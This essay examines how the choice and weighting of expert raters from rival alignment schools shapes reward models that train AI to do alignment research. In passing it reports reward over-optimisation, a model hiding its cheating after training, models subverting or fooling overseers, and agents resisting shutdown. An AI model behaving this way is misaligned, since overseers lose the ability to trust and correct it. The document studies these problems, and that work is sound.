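# Choosing and combining raters from rival schools when expert ratings train AI to do alignment research

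## How expert ratings become a reward, and which schools disagree

Alignment research is the technical study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it concerns future systems whose work people may be unable to check. Human researchers are few, and they work slowly compared with the pace of AI development, so a leading proposal is to have AI systems do a growing share of the research.

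Training an AI to do alignment research requires a signal that separates good research from bad. A program can supply that signal for many coding and mathematics tasks, but for much of alignment research, experts have to rate what the AI produces. Training then pushes the AI towards whatever earns high ratings. These experts belong to schools, which are groups of alignment researchers who share views on what the problem is, which methods can solve it and what counts as progress. One school may admire a plan that another considers a distraction. Whoever chooses the raters and the rule for combining their ratings therefore helps determine what kind of research the AI learns to do.

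### Why people have to judge

No accepted test shows whether an alignment method will work on systems more capable than today's. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, explain that alignment researchers lack the direct measurement available to engineers improving a model's capabilities, who train it, run a benchmark, change something and repeat. The equivalent for alignment would be to put a very capable AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers study stand-ins such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and small models with deliberately planted flaws. Someone must then judge how far a result on a stand-in applies to the very capable AI. Bowkis and colleagues call this a fuzzy task, one without clear criteria, on which reasonable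 experts may disagree, in contrast to a crisp task such as proving a theorem, where success can be checked and experts reliably agree.

Mathematical proof cannot, in general, settle whether a system is aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal on the problem of deciding whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property on every possible input. The problem is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, so no known method solves it quickly as networks grow. For architectures that can run any program, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gets every case right. The problem may still be tractable for restricted systems and special properties, but a general-purpose certificate of alignment looks unlikely.

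Alignment research varies in how much its evaluation depends on judgment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some of it is "number-go-up" research, which has a clear metric, such as how often a model flatters its user or cheats on a test. AI systems already do this kind of research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, with the caveat that the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

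Carlsmith's next category is what he calls normal science. Researchers can't use a single number to decide whether an experiment was worth running or what its result means, but their ideas must fit a body of data and make predictions that others can test. Biology and physics show that experts can reach consensus this way. He also includes mathematics, because people have long been fairly good at checking it.

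Conceptual research is work that experiments and mathematics can't yet test when someone has to evaluate it, so people judge it by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include overall safety strategies and accounts of how an AI might come to threaten people. Einstein's relativity, despite its depth, falls outside this category because experiments and mathematics could test it. Carlsmith rates the human record on conceptual questions as weak, citing long-running disputes in philosophy and futurism. He also observes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good, which makes the goal of matching the top human experts ambiguous, since it doesn't specify top "according to who?"

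### The training loop

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The AI in training, called the policy, receives a research task and writes several outputs. A group of people, the rater pool, then scores each output or picks the better of two. Training needs far more judgments than people can give, so developers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments. The reward model then scores the policy's outputs in the raters' place.

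When the ratings are comparisons, the reward model commonly rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(y) for the score that the reward model gives to output y. Then

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The chance that a rater prefers y to z depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if y scores one point higher, and about 88% if y scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual comparisons as probable as possible. The formula has a single r for all raters, so each output still gets one score even when raters disagree. The resulting ranking tends to follow each output's Borda score, which is how often it would beat a randomly drawn alternative when judged by a randomly drawn rater.

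Reinforcement learning then changes the policy. In one common variant, the policy generates a group of outputs for the same task and the reward model scores each one. The update makes outputs that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Repeated over thousands of tasks, this shifts the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. Early in training, the raters usually like the outputs it scores highly. Later, the policy starts producing outputs that the reward model overrates, and the predicted score keeps rising while the raters' actual opinion falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The standard remedy is to pause training, have the raters judge the policy's current outputs, retrain the reward model on those judgments and resume.

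### A trial on alignment research

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ran this loop on alignment research. Their policy was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. For each research proposal, it had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment that a single researcher could finish in about a week. The proposals were all empirical and came from two training programmes for alignment researchers. Ye and Benton used about 300 for training and 60 for testing.

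Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger Anthropic model, rated all the plans in place of a human expert. It wrote a report on each plan's strengths and weaknesses, then scored the plan from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher and 100 that of a world-class one. The Bradley-Terry formula was not used because it takes comparisons, and these ratings were scores.

Ye and Benton first trained Haiku on Opus's scores with no reward model in between. After about 100,000 scored plans, the average score Opus gave had risen by 18 points. They stopped there because further training made the outputs lose their variety. They used the 18-point gain as the ceiling when measuring cheaper methods.

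Letting Haiku grade its own plans with the instructions written for Opus needed the least expert input. This recovered 39% of the gain, about seven points, before over-optimisation set in. That figure depends on monitoring, because Ye and Benton checked the policy against Opus every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before the decline. Giving Haiku a grading rubric distilled from Opus's feedback recovered about 35%, using roughly a thirtieth of the expert samples that direct training had used.

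Fine-tuning worked much better. When Ye and Benton trained the reward model on Opus's full written gradings, and updated it with new ones as the policy changed, Haiku recovered the whole 18 points with a tenth of the samples. In the lighter of two versions, the reward model started with 3,000 gradings and received 1,500 more after every 250 steps.

The written reasons seem to matter. In a parallel experiment on short stories, a reward model trained only on scores over-optimised within 200 steps in every round, while one trained on full critiques held up far better. Agreement with the raters at the outset is a useful sign, but it doesn't guarantee that training will raise their scores. To a first approximation, training on a reward model whose scores correlate with the expert's should raise the expert's score, but in the same experiment Ye and Benton found that this estimate predicted improvement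 even in stretches where the expert's score was falling.

The model that awarded the 18 points also provided the scores used in training, so the gain shows only that the loop can move a policy a long way towards one rater's taste in research with a modest number of ratings. The experiment did not test whether human alignment researchers would prefer the new plans. It also involved no disagreement between raters, because it used only one. That rater was instructed to draw on "general research taste and expertise in empirical alignment research", which is the standard of one school.

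Over-optimisation in this experiment is a gap between the reward model and the rater. Bowkis and colleagues also worry about a gap between the rater and the truth. Where human judgment is systematically wrong, a policy that learns to satisfy it will make fewer of the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors will mostly be ones they miss. More ratings of the same kind would not help with this.

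### The schools

Schools of alignment research have no formal membership, so any division is rough. Much of the disagreement stems from how hard people think alignment is. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo notes that the harder someone believes the problem to be, the more likely they are to see most existing work as useless or even harmful. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest and most pessimistic writers, as an example. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, has defended research on it.

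Empirical researchers run experiments on the models that exist. Carlsmith, who is sympathetic, points out that they have better access to their subject than neuroscientists do, because they can inspect a model's internals as well as its behaviour and test hypotheses at computer speed. One result he cites is that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misbehave well outside coding. Another study found that training against bad intentions in a model's written reasoning hid its cheating without removing it. The school holds that experiments help a young field settle its arguments, because a wrong idea about models eventually leads to a wrong prediction. Experiments can also test tools, such as debates between AIs, that people would need to judge harder research. Empirical researchers don't have to be optimists. Those in AI control, for instance, assume that a model is already trying to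 subvert its overseers and look for ways to get useful work from it regardless.

Conceptual researchers worry that the decisive failures may appear only once an AI can deceive the people supervising it, when a good record on weaker models would be little evidence of safety. So they try to work out in advance what could go wrong, and why, in systems that do not exist yet. Agent foundations is the most abstract part of this work. It seeks precise accounts of agency, goals and optimisation, in the hope of learning what any aligned agent must be like, whatever it runs on, and eventually of designing one that stays safe when it reflects on and changes itself. As part of its record, the school can cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, an early case for taking the alignment problem seriously, and the 2019 analysis of risks from learned optimisation by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, both of which Carlsmith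 counts as conceptual. He thinks more such work will probably be necessary on the way to safe superintelligence. He says some people in the field consider it basically the only kind that matters, while others consider it basically irrelevant.

Formal and theoretical researchers want guarantees. A reply to Ngo's essay describes their standard well: a "fragile" method is enough if people can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one, but a problem that allows no failures requires a "robust" method. By this standard, precise mathematical statements are close to a requirement. One programme, Guaranteed-Safe AI, aims for AI that delivers its outputs (such as code) with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal specification, given a model of the world. Another, called asymptotic guarantees, accepts that full verification may be too hard and tries to prove that a safety process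 would work in the limit, with enough good data and training. Carlsmith's categories divide this school's work, since he treats mathematics as normal science but lists attempts to formalise agency under conceptual research. That seems right, because a referee can check the proof, but whether the definition captures agency is again a matter of judgment.

### How the Shallow Review labels the work

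The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the research group Arb Research, is a more detailed map that sorts some 800 links into research agendas. It labels agendas by approach and target case, both adapted from a grid in Ngo's essay. The approach is engineering (iterating on a model's outputs), behavioural (understanding how outputs depend on inputs), cognitive (understanding the algorithms inside the model) or maths and philosophy (supplying concepts for the other approaches). The target case is how bad a situation the work is meant for. In the optimistic case, which the entries call "average", a model's written reasoning is faithful and dangerous capabilities turn out harder to achieve than alignment. In the worst case, power-seeking is widespread and models can deceive without having practised. The pessimistic case lies in between.

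| Agenda | Approach | Target case | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable features) | engineering / cognitive | average | 50–100 |
| Lie and deception detectors | cognitive | pessimistic | 10–50 |
| Reverse engineering of a model's internal circuits | cognitive | worst | 100–200 |
| Guaranteed-Safe AI | cognitive / engineering | worst | 10–100 |
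| Tiling agents (self-modification that preserves an agent's goals) | cognitive | worst | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory (formal predictions about traits such as power-seeking) | maths / philosophy | worst | 1–10 |

The largest agenda by far is iterative alignment, the review's term for the routine adjustment of models by post-training teams at most AI companies. According to the review, more than 500 people work on it "in some sense".

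The labels do not match the schools. Reverse engineering, which involves experiments on present-day models, has the same two labels as tiling agents, which is theory. Ngo drew the grid to argue that worst-case and cognitive research deserves priority, and he placed agent foundations in the corner he favoured. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, describe themselves as non-specialists in almost everything they reviewed, and admit that they captured mostly legible work. They also wrote the rationale for each agenda. The one for iterative alignment is a series of hopeful assumptions that reads more like a critic's summary than a practitioner's.

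The schools share more worries than methods. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* counts how many agendas address each item on a list of classic alignment problems. Twenty-nine address goals that generalise wrongly outside training, and 26 address the danger of a superintelligence fooling its supervisors. Only six address the claim that an agent with almost any goal has reason to resist shutdown or correction, a long-standing concern of the conceptual school. The counts are the reviewers' guesses and don't show how many people work on each problem.

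Researchers often fit into more than one school, and the review lets people and papers appear in more than one place. It lists a safety case sketch by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues under both debate and asymptotic guarantees. Geoffrey Irving is even harder to place. Carlsmith classifies Irving's 2018 proposal for AI safety via debate as conceptual research, the review names Irving among the people working on asymptotic guarantees, and other researchers have since studied debate experimentally.

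## Why the choice of raters is a choice of research agenda

The claim that whoever chooses the raters helps determine the AI's research rests on a short argument:

1. Schools score the same work differently, and each school's scores lean in a consistent direction.
2. A reward model trained on all the ratings together learns roughly their average.
3. Reinforcement learning turns small differences in reward into large differences in what the policy writes.
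4. The mix of schools in the pool therefore steers the policy towards some kinds of research and away from others.

### Ten raters and four outputs

An invented example shows that a small change in the pool of raters can change the result. Six empirical researchers, three conceptual researchers and one formal researcher score four outputs from 0 to 10. For simplicity, raters from the same school agree on every score.

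| Output | Empirical (6 raters) | Conceptual (3) | Formal (1) | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a method that lowers a model's score on a deception benchmark | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6.3 |
| B: an argument that a whole class of methods will fail | 2 | 9 | 5 | 4.4 |
| C: a theorem about oversight | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4.8 |
| D: an experiment on a prediction the schools dispute | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.9 |

D comes first although it is no school's favourite. The ranking can change without any rater changing their mind about the four outputs. If an empirical rater replaces one conceptual rater, A rises to 7.0, D stays at 6.9, and the policy is rewarded most for the benchmark method. If each school instead gets equal weight, A drops to last place with 4.67, behind D (6.67), C (6.00) and B (5.33).

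The example assumes very large gaps between schools, up to seven points on the same output. We would need ratings from real schools to know whether they differ by nearly that much.

### Shared views or individual noise

One objection is that most disagreement between experts has nothing to do with schools. Raters get tired, misread things and differ in how harshly they grade. Aczel et al. (2025) note in *The present and future of peer review* that peer reviewers of the same work often disagree.

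Noise of this kind hides a school's lean in a small sample but averages out in a large one. If each rating is off at random by about two points, the mean of ten ratings is uncertain by about 0.6, so a lead of 0.1 on a single output could easily be chance. With 10,000 ratings of each kind of work, the uncertainty falls to 0.02. A lean that a school's members share doesn't shrink as ratings are added, so the objection succeeds only if that shared lean is close to zero.

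The best evidence on alignment raters comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of whether AI models can predict which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten empirical researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also stated how confident they were. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

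Before discussion, raters' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion they matched 49% of the time, so talking did not increase agreement overall. But agreement was 68% on the judgments that raters still held with strong confidence after discussion, which made up only about a fifth of the comparisons. Discussion seems to have made strong confidence a better guide to which judgments other people would share.

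Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, e.g. how well a technique will generalise or how future AIs will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty, or different ways of combining them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
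| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text, unclear instructions and gaps in knowledge account for 37% of the disagreement, and more care would remove most of that. Another 44% comes from different expectations and different weights, which are the kinds of differences that divide schools. In one conversation, a researcher defended a proposal as the simplest first step, while the partner found it lacking in novelty and preferred another. They understood each other but kept their rankings. The objection that disagreement is just noise looks about half right for this panel, but its ten members all belonged to one school. A mixed panel would presumably have more disagreement that persists after raters understand each other.

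Studies of other sciences come closer to measuring how a school of thought biases its members' ratings. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The sociology of scientific validity*, examined reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE. Reviewers scored a manuscript about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were to its authors in the network of co-authors. Favours between friends can't explain all of this, because distant reviewers also gave higher scores than very distant ones, and neither had much to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to schools of thought.

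On a ten-point scale, that would be nearly 0.4 points per step, which is far smaller than the gaps in the ten-rater example but larger than the 0.1 that separated A from D after one rater was replaced. PLOS ONE also tells its reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. Raters of alignment research have to judge importance as well, and the schools disagree more about that.

Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found a similar bias in grant review at the US National Institutes of Health. Evaluators were more biased about projects in their own area, but also better at telling good ones from bad.

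AI experts' views on risk also vary with what they have read. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Random noise would not produce that pattern. However, the survey asked for beliefs, not ratings of research, and people may skip the literature because they are unconcerned.

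All of this makes a consistent lean likely, but its size in alignment research is unknown because none of these studies had rival alignment schools score the same outputs.

### From average ratings to the policy's output

The safest premise is that a reward model learns the average. Developers usually train a model on numerical scores by minimising squared error, and the single prediction that minimises it is the mean. A model trained on comparisons tends to rank outputs by their Borda scores, which also depend on who is in the pool. Either way, the average is taken over ratings rather than over raters, so a rater who contributes five times as many ratings as another has five times the weight.

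Amplification depends more on the details. A common version of the group-based update described earlier subtracts the group's average from each output's score, then divides by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose half the outputs resemble A and score 7.0, and half resemble D and score 6.9. The average is 6.95 and the spread is 0.05, so every A-like output gets +1 and every D-like output gets −1. Scores of 9 and 2 would have given the same result. In real training, outputs also differ in many other ways, so the gap between kinds of work would make up only a small part of each update, but it would favor A-like work every time, over thousands of tasks.

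Many developers also penalise the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best the policy can do is to multiply its original odds of writing A over D by

exp((r(A) − r(D)) / β)

A reward gap of 0.1 raises the odds by about 10% when β = 1 and nearly 150-fold when β = 0.02. A small difference in reward can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on β, which the developer sets.

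The choice of tasks also shapes the research agenda. Ye and Benton asked for an experiment that one person could finish in a week, so the policy would not have answered with a theorem, whichever raters they chose. A developer who sets the share of experimental, conceptual and mathematical tasks has already settled much of the agenda, and the raters then decide what counts as good work within each kind. Raters have the most influence when the task leaves the kind of research open, such as a request for the most useful next project.

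### Who sits in real pools

TASTE's raters came from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and Constellation, a research centre. The empirical school's standards also shaped the benchmark in other ways. The research questions came from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship in empirical safety research. An AI agent chose which generated proposals to keep, and it treated similarity to those 93 as a sign of quality. Raters were asked to grade as if they were mentors on the fellowship, and a top score meant an idea that would make a good post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. A conceptual researcher on this panel would have had few outputs like B or C to score, and would have had to grade the rest by the empirical school's standard.

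The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one rater who was strongly confident after discussion had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they limited how often any one proposal could appear. Other raters agreed with the resulting answers 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best of the 19 AI models tested, matched them 60% of the time, and most of the other models did no better than chance.

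After these filters, two of the ten researchers supplied the answers for 65 of the 92 pairs, and four supplied none. The answers favoured proposals that AI models judged to be more novel and harder to complete, but were only weakly linked to how important the models judged the proposals to be. These preferences may reflect those two researchers more than the group of ten.

A benchmark needs questions with agreed answers, so filters that raise agreement make sense there. The same filtering would be harmful in training data from a mixed pool. Suppose a developer keeps only those pairs from the ten-rater example on which at least eight raters agree. Of the six possible pairs, only C and D would remain, because nine of the ten raters prefer D to C. Every comparison involving A or B would be dropped, because those comparisons divide the schools. The reward model would still score outputs like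 A and B, but the raters' judgments of A and B would not have influenced those scores.

Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) draws on the conceptual school. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe it as 560 short texts that take positions on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, with 1,461 arguments against them. Emery Cooper, a conceptual researcher, rated all but 16 of the arguments. The total of 2,140 ratings includes second opinions from others. LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which scores AI models. A test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory make up 20% each. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

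LMCA's raters score each argument from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- centrality: how much the position depends on the claims under attack
- strength: how far the argument refutes those claims
- correctness: how much of what it says is true
- clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing
- single issue: whether it sticks to one point
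- overall quality

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had four people rate the same 52 critiques, and two more people rate some of them. The detailed figures on agreement come from a smaller, earlier version of the dataset, with 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings, 946 of them Cooper's. They measured disagreement as a weighted average of the gaps on the various dimensions. At first, individual raters were 0.08 to 0.13 away from what became the group's final average. After seven or eight hours of meetings, they were 0.06 to 0.07 away, and only three large disagreements remained. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away.

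In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was, although they held opposite views of its conclusion. This is mildly encouraging for a pool of raters from rival schools, because it suggests asking them how well an argument works before asking whether the research is worth doing. But this was one critique, not a test across schools. The raters were a small circle of collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

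Raters who agree on average can also differ widely on a single item. One text claims that lacking money does not make a person less free. Three raters gave a critique of it overall scores between 0.70 and 0.78, and Cooper gave it 0.35. Most of the dataset has only Cooper's rating, so a similar difference there would go unnoticed. Epoch AI describes the LMCA score as a model's correlation with the average of the experts' overall ratings, but for most arguments that average is one person's rating. The LMCA team has since fine-tuned a model to judge conceptual reasoning, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests using the method to develop reward models.

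The kind of discussion both projects used may also bias scores downward. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing criticism than to raise one after seeing praise. Whether the other evaluators worked in a similar field made no measurable difference. In a mixed pool, the stronger response to criticism would probably lower scores for A and B, which each have strong critics, more than for D.

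One opinion poll shows how readily people contest the make-up of a panel. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) is a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. It put statements about alignment to what its *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* called "a panel of 14 alignment researchers", and then to the wider community on an online forum. One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering) matters more than work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the community −1.2.

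Howie Lempel, a reader, objected that about five of the 14 panel members worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience and at least two more focused on suffering, while nobody would claim that about half of core alignment researchers work on such things. The organisers agreed that the panel leaned towards s-risks, but replied that it helped to have people who had thought deeply about the subject. Li found the same trade-off at the National Institutes of Health, where the people who knew an area best were also the most biased about it. The panel was small and divided enough that its true lean could be close to zero, and the forum's voters were self-selected. But if a developer had trained a reward model on these answers, the choice between the panel and the voters would have decided which kind of work scored higher.

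### Four ways to fill the seats

Developers can choose whichever raters are available, draw from each school in proportion to its size, draw equal numbers from each school, or have specialists rate only work in their own field. In the ten-rater example, these rules produce very different rewards.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience, empirical raters only | 9 | 2 | 4 | 7 | A |
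| Convenience, conceptual raters only | 2 | 9 | 5 | 7 | B |
| Headcount (6, 3 and 1) | 6.3 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 6.9 | D |
| Equal seats per school | 4.67 | 5.33 | 6.00 | 6.67 | D |
| Specialists only | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | A, B and C tie |

TASTE and LMCA both used raters who were convenient to recruit. This is cheap, and people with similar training need less explanation. It is reasonable for a benchmark that states its scope, as TASTE does, but a poor basis for a general reward for alignment research, because the raters will share the outlook of whichever network the developer recruits from.

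Allocating raters by each school's headcount requires a judgment about whom to count. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment and at most ten on tiling agents. If every post-training engineer counts as an alignment researcher, a ten-person panel has no seat for tiling agents or several other theoretical agendas. A school's size also reflects what companies and funders have chosen to pay for, so choosing raters by size could help the largest school stay the largest. The choice may also affect human researchers because, as Li points out in Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, people who expect reviewers to be biased against their field may invest less in it.

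Weighting schools equally protects small schools but gives power to whoever defines the schools. If the empirical school were split into two, such as AI control and interpretability, and both kept the same scores, there would be four schools and A would climb from last place to second with 5.75. Equal weighting also gives individual quirks more influence when a school has few raters. In the ten-rater pool, the one formal researcher's score would count six times as much as each empirical researcher's. Inferring the schools from patterns in the ratings, instead of asking people where they belong, might make the divisions less arbitrary.

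Baig and colleagues recommend organising future data collection around researchers' narrower areas of expertise, and Li's results partly support this. The benefits of reviewers' expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias at the National Institutes of Health, so seeking impartial outsiders could have made funding decisions worse.

Matching raters to their specialty, however, lets each school judge itself when outputs from different schools are compared. A, B and C all get 9 from their own side, so the reward no longer reflects which kind of research is more valuable and instead favors the school that grades most generously. D, the experiment that might settle a dispute between the schools, comes last because only its empirical raters score it, and they give it a 7. Specialists are better suited to comparing outputs within a field, where a generous grader is generous to all of them.

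Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that excluding close colleagues won't remove this sort of bias, and recommend reviewers from diverse professional networks. A developer can follow both pieces of advice by giving every output to a specialist and at least one rater from each of the other schools, and recording which school each rating came from. The work would fall hardest on small schools. TASTE's four ratings per proposal, with discussion, took about 90 hours of researchers' time for 135 proposals. If every output needs a rating from every school, a school with ten members has to supply as many hours as one with 500.

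## Finding schools in the ratings instead of asking raters their affiliation

A developer who wants every school to rate every output must first know which school each rater belongs to. The simplest way is to ask. A declared school is one that a rater names or that the developer infers from the rater's employer, job title or publications. A latent school is a group of raters with similar scoring patterns, whatever they call themselves.

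A rater's declared school can differ from the one their ratings suggest. An interpretability researcher at an AI company may have read a lot of agent foundations and score plans much as a conceptual researcher would. Two colleagues on the same team may disagree about whether benchmark results mean anything. Declared schools are still useful for recruitment, because schools can't be found in the ratings until people have rated the same outputs.

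### Separating harshness from outlook

One way to look for latent schools is a factor model, which splits each score into parts:

score = overall mean + rater's leniency + output's general quality + (rater's position × output's position) + noise

In the ten-rater example, the overall mean is 5.6. Empirical raters average 5.5, so their leniency is −0.1. Output A, the benchmark method, averages 6.3, so its general quality is +0.7. These terms add up to a predicted score of 6.2 from an empirical rater for A. The actual score is 9, so the product of the two positions must account for the remaining 2.8.

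Each rater and each output has a position, a number that a computer calculates to fit the ratings as closely as possible. The product of a rater's position and an output's position is added to the score, raising it if the signs match and lowering it if they differ. The best fit here puts empirical raters at +1, the formal rater at −0.95 and conceptual raters at −1.7. Output A is at +2.8, B at −2.4, C at −0.5 and D at +0.2. When an empirical rater judges A, the product adds 1 × 2.8 to the score, which closes the gap. The fit doesn't show what the scale measures, so someone has to look at the outputs at each end and decide.

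This one scale accounts for 91% of the variation left after leniency and general quality, but it does not identify the formal school as separate. It places the formal rater as a milder conceptual one and predicts a score of about 5.5 for the theorem, C, which that rater gave a 9. A second scale would fix this, but in real ratings it would be hard to distinguish from one person's quirks.

Leaving out the leniency term can create schools that don't exist. Suppose a seventh empirical researcher has the same views as the first six but marks everything two points lower, giving A to D scores of 7, 0, 2 and 5. A program that groups raters by raw scores might put this person in a separate school. Subtracting each rater's own average gives all seven the same scores: +3.5, −3.5, −1.5 and +1.5.

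This correction works only if raters see a similar mix of outputs. If a conceptual researcher scores only benchmark methods, a low average could reflect harshness or a low opinion of benchmark methods, and the model cannot separate the two. Having all raters score a common set of outputs from several kinds of research would avoid the problem.

Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people who had scored AI responses from 0 to 100. Raj fitted each person an offset for leniency and a slope for how widely their scores spread. Estimates based on few ratings were unreliable, so Raj pulled those further towards the average. This method cut prediction error by 8.6% compared with using one offset and slope for everyone.

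Raj found that declared traits explained little of these differences. Of six traits, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was reliably linked to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. A declared school might better predict a rater's position, which is different from leniency.

Asking raters to compare two outputs removes the effect of leniency, since a harsh rater is harsh to both. But comparisons can also make schools hard to detect. If six of the ten raters prefer A to B, the two sides may belong to different schools, or all ten may be torn and each choose A 60% of the time. According to the review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue that two-way choices alone can be too little to tell hidden groups apart. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how a forced choice can make indifference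 look like disagreement.

A developer can reduce both problems by recording who made each comparison, collecting many comparisons from each rater and allowing "no clear preference" as an answer. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), single annotations did not reliably reveal who had written them, but averages over many annotations by the same person formed increasingly distinct clusters.

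### Sorting raters into groups

A factor model gives each rater a place on a scale. A mixture model instead assumes that raters come from a fixed number of groups, and finds the groups by alternating between two guesses:

1. Choose the number of groups and guess how each would score the outputs.
2. Assign each rater to the group whose scores fit theirs best.
3. Recalculate each group's scores from its current members.
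4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a version of this procedure for comparisons. The result can depend on the first guess, so running the procedure from several starting points is sensible.

With two groups, the best split of the ten-rater pool puts the six empirical raters in one group and everyone else in the other. The formal rater joins the conceptual raters because the formal rater's scores are closer to theirs than to the empirical raters' scores. With three groups, the procedure recovers the original schools, but that is easy when members of a school agree on every score.

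Some versions let a rater belong partly to several groups, which would suit researchers who straddle schools. *L2CU* (2026), which is about people who label images, calculates partial memberships and then assigns each person to the closest profile. It first excludes anyone who supplied too few labels. In alignment research, the same rule could remove a small school whose members had little time to rate.

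### Testing for one shared standard

Before dividing raters into groups, a developer can use cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, to check whether a single standard explains the raters' answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, designed it for researchers who know neither the right answers to their questions nor which informants know them. Romney et al. assume that one answer key applies to everybody, that people answer independently, and that each person's chance of knowing the answer is the same for every question.

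Call that chance D for each person. If a question has L possible answers and people guess when they don't know, then

P(persons i and j give the same answer) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

Two people with D values of 0.8 and 0.5 should agree on 70% of true-or-false questions. The researcher estimates the D values from how often each pair agrees. If the assumptions hold, one factor should explain several times as much of the agreement as the next, and everyone should have a positive value on it.

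Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions. The first factor was over five times as large as the second. The D values correlated at 0.93 with estimates from the students' actual marks, and the method got every answer right except one. That error shows that a shared standard can be wrong, since most students mistakenly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

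A second test shows that a pool of raters can lack a common standard without dividing into schools. People in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold remedies. On contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. On remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the first factor. Romney and colleagues then checked whether the other 12 formed a culture of their own. They didn't, since their first two factors explained 24% and 22% of the variance.

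The relative size of the factors can also hide a split between schools. In the ten-rater example, empirical and conceptual raters' scores correlate at −0.77, but the first factor of the correlations is still more than seven times as large as the second because the two schools disagree so consistently. The split is visible only in the signs of the raters' values on the first factor, which are positive for the empirical raters and negative for the other four.

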